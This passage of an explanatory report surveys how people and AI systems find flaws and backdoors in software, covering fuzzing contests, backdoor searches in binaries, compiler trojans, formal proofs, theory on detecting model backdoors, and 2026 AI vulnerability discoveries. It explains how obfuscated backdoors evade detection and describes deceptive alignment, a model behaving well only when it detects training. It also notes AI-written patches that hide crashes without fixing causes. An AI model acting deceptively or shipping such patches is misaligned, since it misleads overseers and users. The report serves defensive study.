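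Individual teams also missed flaws that the plain fuzzer could find, mostly for mundane reasons. Some systems ran out of disk space or memory on large projects. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that checked each input once discarded the input that triggered it. Another could be detected only with a particular error detector, which only one team had used correctly. Some of the seven flaws that neither the fuzzer nor any team found were in a library for PDF files, where one flaw kept making the program hang, which prevented the search from reaching others.

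Repairing flaws was less reliable than finding them. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI programming agents the inputs that triggered the flaws and asked for patches. Human reviewers examined the patches that passed every automatic check and judged 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other to be wrong. Some prevented the crash without removing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Such a patch can leave a hidden flaw in code that people now believe is safe.

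The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in 10 projects, 12 of which the systems patched, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found another 83 in paid searches by March 2026. The organisers know that the systems missed nine of the 63 planted flaws, but nobody knows how many real ones they missed.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

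Users often receive only the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the names and comments that make source code readable. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find backdoors in such programs. They added backdoors to open source network software, including a web server and a program for remote logins, then compiled it. The agents had free tools that turn machine instructions back into rough source code. In most tasks, they had to identify exactly where the backdoor began.

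The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. The researchers had not hidden the backdoors carefully and thought a skilled specialist could spot them relatively easily. In one case they added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that gives devices their network addresses, so that it would run any command placed in a certain kind of message. Claude found the function and saw that it ran commands, but decided this was probably a normal feature and moved on without checking where the commands came from. Freund had made a similar mistake with xz when he suppressed the first Valgrind warning.

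The models also often reported problems that did not exist. When Grabowski and colleagues gave them clean programs, this happened 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro described a backdoor in the handling of one setting, but the source code contained no such backdoor.

False alarms can far outnumber real detections because nearly all programs are clean. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the running results page for the same test, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with 49% detection and 17% false alarms. If a company checked 100,000 programs at those rates, and one in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and receive about 17,000 false alarms, nearly 350 for each backdoor found. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false alarm rate below 0.001%, which would give at most about one false alarm in this example.

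One version of GPT-5.2 detected 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. This is promising, but the test has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean programs, which is too few to tell whether the true false-alarm rate is 0.001% or several per cent. The listed models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### Searching without a clean copy

Planted flaws also differ from natural ones in that there is always an earlier version without them. Kokkonis and colleagues use this in their backdoor detector. It fuzzes a new version of a program for ten minutes and checks which services, such as opening a file, each input makes the program request from the operating system. It compares these requests with the program's usual ones and with the old version's response to the same input. On average, the detector caught 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of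 backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

This is a sensible design for guarding against new backdoors. As Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge, it would not help with one that was already in the old version. It also would not help with most flaws that have been in a program from the start, because no clean version has ever existed.

An AI model may be able to compare a flawed program with the original even when the experimenter does not supply the original. *AttackonCTF* (2026) tested four AI detectors on flaws planted in computer chip designs, and each found between 75% and 83% of the flaws. One detector could compare each design with the original, and the other three looked up related material. The similar scores led the researchers to ask whether the models were analysing security or just noticing where a design differed from similar code.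 Any test that plants flaws in well-known open source software raises the same doubt, because a model may have seen the original during training.

Failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than successes. If a reviewer or tool misses a simple planted flaw under good conditions, it will probably miss harder natural ones too. But a high score may only mean that the planted flaws were in frequently executed code or stood out when compared with a known original. The fuzzers, for example, found thousands of inserted bugs but none of the 50 natural ones.

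Planted flaws are a closer match for backdoors, which are also planted in real life. The main difference is the effort put into hiding them. Grabowski and colleagues made little attempt to hide theirs, while Tan hid the xz backdoor carefully and changed it when it began to attract attention. None of these experiments on compiled programs included an opponent who could respond to the search, so a backdoor like Tan's would probably be found less often than their detection rates suggest.

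## What theory says about showing that no flaw remains

The organisers of an experiment know which flaws the searchers missed, but developers of a real system don't, so they need some other reason to believe that nothing dangerous is left. Theorists have worked out how much can be concluded from tests that find no flaws, what a proof adds, and when a hidden backdoor is impossible to detect.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

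If a system fails on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A system with a failure rate of 3/n or more would therefore fail at least once in at least 95% of such test runs. So after n random tests without a failure, testers can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

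To show that a system fails on fewer than one input in a billion, testers need about three billion tests in a row without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test per second. If a chatbot's developer tries a million random prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. If users send a billion prompts a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

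*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this kind of calculation to software such as aircraft controls. It considers a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait about 114 years to see a failure. Requirements this strict can be reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

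Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could save time by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

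Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. This would work very well if the versions failed independently, but Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which the gain was much smaller than independence would imply. Different versions can fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Code review has the same problem, so five reviewers will all miss a subtle flaw more often than you would predict by multiplying their individual chances of missing it.

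Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after seeing it run for t hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a further million is about 0.1%. Anyone who wants to be much more confident needs evidence from outside the test, such as a record of very similar systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

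### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The rule of three applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. OpenSSL's long record of correct replies to ordinary heartbeat requests was excellent evidence that it would handle the next ordinary request correctly, but not that it would correctly handle one that misstated its length.

A secret password makes the gap even wider. Suppose a backdoor opens for one particular string of 16 letters and digits. There are about 5 × 10^28 such strings, so three billion random tests will almost certainly find nothing. The testers can correctly report that the program fails on fewer than one input in a billion, but the person who knows the password can make it fail every time.

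Testers can try to think like attackers instead of choosing inputs at random. This is often a better way to find flaws, but testers lose the statistical guarantee because the rule of three requires random tests. If a thousand clever attacks fail, the testers know only that those attacks fail, and they can't use the rule to bound the chance that the next one will succeed.

### Whether openness favours the attacker

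Public source code helps both attackers and defenders search for flaws. Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that it helps them equally under ideal conditions.

His argument starts from the premise that testers usually find the most frequent flaws first. After t hours of testing and fixing, the remaining flaws are therefore mostly those that take longer than t hours to appear. In a large program, the overall failure rate is then about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code.

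Suppose that closing the source makes every flaw five times as hard to find, which slows attackers down by a factor of five. If the testers also worked without the source, their t hours achieved only as much as t/5 hours with it, so they left more flaws behind. These two effects cancel. If a program tested for 10,000 hours with the source open takes about 10,000 hours to break, so does one tested and attacked with the source closed.

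This result requires a program with many flaws, which people find independently and at random and which developers fix immediately. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions. He wanted to identify what tips the balance in practice, and gave several examples:

- **Related flaws.** The processors that protect cash machine PINs had drawn little outside attention for many years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, as also happened with Log4j after Log4Shell.
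- **Motivation.** Testers whom the vendor pays are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the system. When Sky TV encrypted the channel showing *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally put considerable effort into breaking the encryption.
- **Care in writing.** Programmers may work more carefully if they expect others to read their code. *Increased security through open source* (2008) relies partly on this point in arguing that more secure systems require open source.

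The most important exception concerns rare flaws. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the defender has fixed the attacker's flaw is about 0.1%.

This example is extreme, and it assumes both sides search at random. The data on rediscovery suggest that people often find the same flaws at about the same time. If attackers and defenders use the same tools, a defender who searches first will remove many of the flaws an attacker would have found. The defender is worst off when the attacker uses a different method.

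### Source code that does not match the program

A program can do things that its source code doesn't show, though everyone in this debate assumes otherwise. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to make this happen using the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.

Thompson first changed the compiler so that it recognised Unix's login program and added a master password while translating it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But the compiler was written in the language it translated, so the old version had to compile each new one. Thompson therefore added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new version. After compiling this once, he could delete both changes from the source.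 The source of both programs was now clean, but every newly compiled copy of either would contain the hidden code.

Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect a user from untrusted code. However, his altered compiler grew by one byte each time people recompiled it, according to Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The users noticed and experimented until the self-copying part broke, though Thompson was unsure whether they ever understood what they had found. Like the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor, the extra byte came from a mistake that a more careful attacker could avoid.

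In Wheeler's defense against the attack, the defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting program has different machine instructions from the suspect compiler but should behave the same way if the suspect has not been tampered with. The defender then uses this new program to compile the same source. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler originally compiled itself, the result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, and a mismatch means that something is wrong.

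The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. An attacker could defeat it by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways, but the defender chooses the second compiler and can do so after the attack. Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted himself. The method has since been applied by developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy base for building a whole system. Most of their checks used versions of GCC, which limits how independent the checks were.

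A match shows only that the source code accurately describes the compiler. If the source contains an accidental flaw, both copies will contain it too. Someone still has to read the source, with all the difficulties of code review.

### What a formal proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester would try. In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what a program must do and a mathematical proof that the program does it, and a computer checks each step of the proof. A proof that OpenSSL's heartbeat code never read past the end of a message would have ruled out Heartbleed. Anyone attempting that proof on the flawed code would have got stuck at the missing length check.

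A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be flawed. Trend Reader (2026) gives the example of a specification for a sorting program that requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to include every item in the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. Log4Shell came from a deliberate feature, so a proof that Log4j did what its developers intended would not have ruled out the flaw.

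A proof also relies on parts of the system that it does not cover. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating system core, has a proof of correctness for its C source code, but the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. People have found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof.

A test from 2026 shows both kinds of gap. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, a programming and proof language. According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), the program's own code showed no memory errors in 105 million runs, which is impressive for a kind of software in which such errors are common. But the fuzzing found two bugs. One let an attacker disable the program, because nobody had written a specification that forbade it. The other was a buffer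 overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and that the proof assumed to be correct.

The proof checker can have flaws too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof of a theorem whose real proof in Lean is 13 million lines long. A bug made every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 accept the bogus proof. In August 2026 an advisory on Openwall described a flaw in Lean's kernel, the part that checks the steps of a proof. Once developers fix such a bug, people can recheck existing proofs, so proofs written in good faith should still pass. The greater danger is that someone uses an undiscovered bug to get a false proof accepted for a harmful program.

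In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but could not yet do so for any. Proofs are now becoming easier to write. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI systems to help produce computer-checked proofs for cryptographic code in real use. Easier proof-writing makes it practical to cover more code, but people still have to decide what the specification should say.

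### When a backdoor in a model can be detected

Nobody knows how to write a complete specification of good behaviour for a chatbot, and a model has no readable source code to compare its weights with. Theorists have therefore studied the narrower question of whether a defender can tell when someone has planted a backdoor in a model.

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some planted backdoors are impossible for any efficient test to find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their result concerns a defender who has to judge a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task: to judge whether one particular input is a trigger, at the moment when it arrives. They describe this as a game about functions that answer yes or no, such as a model that flags suspicious tax returns:

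1. The attacker picks a normal function f from some class of functions, and a way of drawing random inputs.
2. A random draw produces the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but can differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and must say which.

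The defender can examine the complete function, and would win half the time by guessing. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look alike. For example, the attacker could start with a function that already had one odd exception and create f* by moving the exception elsewhere. Either way, the defender would see a function with one exception and could not tell whether it was the original.

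If the defender has unlimited computing power, detection depends on how varied the class is. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. Functions that return yes for every number above some cut-off have a dimension of 1, because none of them returns yes for 3 and no for 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor on dε, and never below one half. Reliable detection is therefore possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

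The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers, then uses the labeled sample to predict the function's answer on the input in question. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss every input on which the attacker changed the answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority prediction. If that prediction differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

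Although rarer backdoors are harder to find by random testing, they are therefore easier to catch in this game. The defender does not have to search for the trigger, because it is already in the input being checked, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs is less likely to contaminate the sample. But this strategy takes exponential time, so the theorem does not offer a practical defence for large models.

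With realistic limits on computing, Christiano and colleagues found that the answer depends on the class:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, by relearning and voting |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, faster than by learning |
| All circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

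A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions that ends at a leaf holding the answer. The defender only has to count the questions an input goes through. A leaf 30 questions deep receives about one random input in a billion, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one in a million to leaves at least that deep. An exception for a very rare trigger needs a deep leaf, so an input that reaches one is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer.

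Circuits can represent any program that runs in a reasonable time. The attacker can take a circuit whose answers look random, reverse its answer on the trigger, and then obfuscate the circuit, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but its workings are unreadable. The reversed answer looks as plausible as the original, and the defender cannot find where the circuit treats the trigger differently.

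### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. The sums wrap round at some maximum, as on a clock. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each input looks random, so even if the program is always wrong about x + y, all three answers will be right more than half the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

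Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula. They query the model at random points on a straight line through the original input, extrapolate along the line to that input, and take the median of several attempts. Querying only nearby inputs would be less safe, because an attacker could have corrupted the model's answers to all of them. The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. However, the basic version can multiply the model's ordinary errors by 20 times the number of variables.

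Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. All of these methods assume something about the true answers, such as that they nearly follow a linear formula. They also require the model to be accurate for most inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of random examples. Nobody has shown that good answers to a chatbot's users follow any rule this simple. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

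### How far the theorems apply to ordinary flaws

An impossibility theorem about backdoors shows that a skilled attacker can build one that nobody can find, but not that ordinary training produces such flaws. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to interpret. Finding out how well people can detect flaws in real models requires experiments.

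A guarantee against every attacker is easier to extend to accidental flaws, as long as its assumptions still hold. Goldwasser and colleagues' method works regardless of why a model is wrong on a few inputs, so it would also correct accidental flaws in the simple problems it covers. The relearning strategy offers less assurance against accidents because it depends on the trigger being random. Accidental flaws probably cluster in unusual situations that the training examples covered badly. A relearned copy could easily make the same mistakes, just as separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs.

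Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they were more worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor, but its trigger need not be random. They also consider relearning unsatisfactory here, since a similar learning process would have created the problem. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might identify how the model detects that it is no longer in training, but they have few examples.

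Unlike the defender in the game, developers can examine the training data and the whole training process. A defender who had the secret key used to build the obfuscated circuit could easily find the trigger.

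## Searches of old code by AI systems

In 2026, AI companies used new language models to search old software, including programs that people and fuzzers had been testing for years. The models found thousands of vulnerabilities, a few of them more than 20 years old. Because the old flaws had been in the code all along, the searches were a natural experiment in how changing the searcher affects what is found.

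The experiment was imperfect because the companies brought money and attention as well as better tools. After Log4Shell, attention alone had led people to find four more flaws in Log4j within weeks. But some evidence from 2026 helps separate the effect of better tools from the effect of searching harder.

### How Anthropic searched

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release it to the public at first. Instead it gave access to about 50 partner organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's own staff used the model on open source programs:

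1. The model ranks each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-ranked files. Each copy focuses on a different file, so that they don't all find the same bug. It has the source code and a working copy of the program, in an environment cut off from the internet, and its instructions amount to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
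3. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It finishes by reporting either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with a demonstration.
4. Another copy reads each bug report and judges whether the bug is real and important. This removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

In the third step, the model both interprets the code and tests it, jobs that people and tools had mostly done separately. Fuzzers run a program millions of times without understanding it, while human reviewers understand the code but rarely have time to build a test for every suspicion.

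Carlini and colleagues ran this procedure about 1,000 times on the operating system OpenBSD. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, cost roughly $10,000.

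### Why a reliable check mattered

Language models can convincingly describe flaws that do not exist, as Grabowski and colleagues found when they gave models clean programs. Carlini and colleagues avoided most of this problem by looking mainly for memory errors, such as buffer overflows, which they could confirm with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported 112 bugs checked in this way to Firefox's developers, and all were genuine.

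For some other flaws, a successful attack can serve as the oracle. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that forged the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If the library accepts a forged certificate, that confirms the flaw is real.

An oracle confirms that a program misbehaved but not that the misbehaviour matters, so human specialists also rated the severity of the bugs. In 198 reports they reviewed by April, they gave the same rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level of it 98% of the time.

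The dependence on oracles affects which flaws these searches find. Most of the vulnerabilities whose details Anthropic has published are memory errors, though some are login bypasses and faulty certificate checks. A flaw in a deliberate feature, like Log4Shell, is much harder to confirm than a memory error, and nobody has a comparably reliable check for whether an AI model has a hidden objective.

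### A better searcher or just more searching

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where a program accepts input. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the mildest of five levels of severity, about 100 at the second level and only one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes across the first two levels and took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 had never done. Both models had the same code and number of attempts, so extra attention cannot explain the difference.

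Results from Firefox support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the developers may have searched version 150 harder.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, had never found a remotely exploitable buffer overflow in the Linux kernel before he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports his account of finding several with it, including one that had been there for 23 years. Carlini was already an expert, and the main thing that had changed was the tool.

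These comparisons show that newer models find more flaws than older models do, and more than earlier testing of these programs did. None of the comparisons includes a team of human specialists with the same budget and programs, so they don't show how much a well-funded human audit would have found.

### The OpenBSD crash and an impossible condition

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for putting security first. An attacker could use the flaw to remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The developers have since fixed it.

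TCP numbers the bytes a computer sends, and the receiving computer acknowledges the ones that arrive so the sender can resend the others. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver acknowledge a range of bytes that arrived after a gap. The sender keeps a list of "holes", ranges it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. Each new acknowledgement shrinks or deletes the holes it covers, and may add a hole to the end of the list.

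This code contained two mistakes that looked harmless. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. The missing check usually made no difference, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second mistake mattered when one acknowledgement deleted the only hole in the list and added a new one. The code would then try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. To cause this, the acknowledgement's range had to begin at or before the start of the hole and also after the highest byte that the receiver had already acknowledged. The hole comes before that byte, so no number should meet both conditions.

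This is possible because TCP's numbers go up to about 4.3 billion and then start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by, in effect, taking the shorter way round the clock. This gives the right answer for real traffic, where the numbers are always close together.

Suppose the hole begins at 12 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 1 o'clock. Going the shorter way round, a range that starts at 6:30 is five and a half hours before 12 and five and a half hours after 1. The code therefore treats the range as starting both before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte. Because of the first mistake, a stranger could send such a number.

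A reviewer who looked at each part of this code separately could reasonably have moved on. The missing check seemed to have no effect, the crash seemed unreachable, and the method of comparing numbers was correct for every number that legitimate software sends. Only someone who considered all three together would have seen the danger. Viega had warned of such combinations in 2000.

Random testing would also have had trouble triggering the crash, though a crash is easy to detect. Only numbers in the narrow arc opposite the two points on the clock cause the crash. If those points were 1,000 bytes apart, about one random number in 4.3 million would fall in the arc, and the fuzzer would first have to set up a connection with exactly one hole.

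### The FFmpeg flaw and slice number 65,535

FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Researchers have fed it millions of generated video files and written papers on how to fuzz software like it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, one of the most widely used video formats.

H.264 divides each frame of a video into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes uses pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. It first sets every entry in the table to 65,535, meaning "no slice yet".

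The marker works as long as no real slice has that number. Ordinary videos use a handful of slices per frame, but the code set no upper limit. Numbering starts at zero, so if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535. When FFmpeg processes a block in that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the missing neighbour beyond the edge and finds the marker. The marker matches the slice's number, so FFmpeg treats the neighbour as real and writes outside its memory.

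Programmers commonly fill tables with this marker, so a reviewer would have little reason to suspect it. A fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos will almost never produce a valid frame with the exact number of slices needed to trigger the bug. The faulty comparison runs whenever FFmpeg decodes an ordinary H.264 video, so a tester measuring how much of the code had run would have counted it as covered. Ordinary videos therefore reach the bug without triggering it, a distinction that Hazimeh and Herrera make.

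A reader can find the flaw by asking what happens when the slice counter reaches the marker's value, without trying billions of videos. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results had suggested that a better tool could bring this kind of gain.

The flaw let an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this into a working attack. Its age can be counted from 2003, when the developers introduced the marker, or from 2010, when someone reorganised the code and made the marker a vulnerability.

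### A PHP weakness that a developer noticed in 2024

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities that could let a stranger run code on many web servers. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that hundreds of websites went offline that day while their operators worked on the problem. The flaws concern how PHP manages memory and recovers from errors, and had existed for decades, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026).

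People noticed one of these flaws before AI systems did. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. A developer saw the first signs of the underlying weakness while fixing one of the auditors' findings. The team considered that someone might be able to exploit it, but found no concrete way to do so, and other problems seemed more urgent.

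The developers worked out several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

In summer 2026 the security company Calif began an audit of PHP as part of an OpenAI programme for open source projects. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to use the same weakness to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Fixing it then became the foundation's top priority, and the release came 71 days later.

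This work therefore mainly proved that a known weakness was dangerous. According to Sabin, researchers at the security company Wiz, who found another way to exploit the weakness, wrote that an attack required an exceptionally complex chain of steps. Newer models are much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had done so with flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test. Postponing a fix because nobody has found a way to exploit the bug is now riskier than it was in 2024.

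Someone else may have known about the PHP flaws. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online only two or three days later, so the attacker had probably heard about the flaws privately or found one independently.

### Server firmware without a maintainer

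Firmware is the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. Most server manufacturers build theirs from an open source project called EDK II. In 2026 Google and Anthropic each used AI to find the same critical flaw in the part of EDK II that lets a server load its operating system over a network. An attacker on that network could use the flaw to run code before the operating system started, though only while the server was starting up this way.

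The faulty code dates from April 2008. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's account that maintainers had since revised the code four times and security auditors and fuzzing projects had examined it. In January 2024, researchers published nine other flaws in the same package of networking code.

The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that the package had no designated maintainer after mid-2023. In February 2026 the project ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention. But the flaw was already 15 years old when the package lost its maintainer, so the lack of one explains at most why the flaw went undiscovered for the last few years.

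Google's firmware team found the flaw in May with a system that uses Google's Gemini models. Before an engineer reads a report, the system cross-checks the suspected flaw and tests whether an attacker could reach it. Anthropic found the same flaw in early September with an unreleased model that had only the source code, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers.

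The project added the fix to its code on 15 October, but server owners have to wait for each manufacturer to build and test its own version. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that this could take months.

### How often AI systems find the same flaws

Calif and OpenAI reported the PHP flaw on the same day, and Google and Anthropic found the firmware flaw about four months apart. Both flaws had existed for at least 18 years. The short gaps suggest that at about the same time, several groups acquired tools capable of finding these flaws. Anthropic concluded that other people with similar tools could have found the firmware flaw too.

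These two cases became well known partly because two parties were involved, so they do not establish how common rediscovery is. Larger counts suggest it is less common than these cases might imply. About five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted only two marked duplicates among Anthropic's roughly 26,000 findings. For comparison, Herr and colleagues had found that 12.7% of serious vulnerabilities in four large projects had more than one finder.

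The true rate of duplicates is almost certainly higher than VulnCheck's figure. Fewer than one in ten of the findings had reached a maintainer by then, and maintainers are usually the ones who would recognise a duplicate. Anthropic also counts a real bug as valid even if someone else has already reported it. Stenberg and the PHP developers both complain about duplicate reports. Nobody has yet reliably measured how often different AI systems find the same flaw.

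### HAWK and two years of expert review

AI systems have also found flaws in designs not yet in use. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that would withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

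The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which is measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work an attacker must do. If breaking a key was supposed to take 2^128 steps, halving its strength would reduce this to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

Comparing two years with 60 hours exaggerates the difference, because the design was open to review for two years but experts spent only part of that time working on it. The case is still strong evidence that a model can find something specialists have missed, because the specialists were looking for exactly this kind of weakness. Other mathematicians could also check the attack, so they did not have to trust the model's output. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so there was nothing to patch.

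### What the sceptics point out

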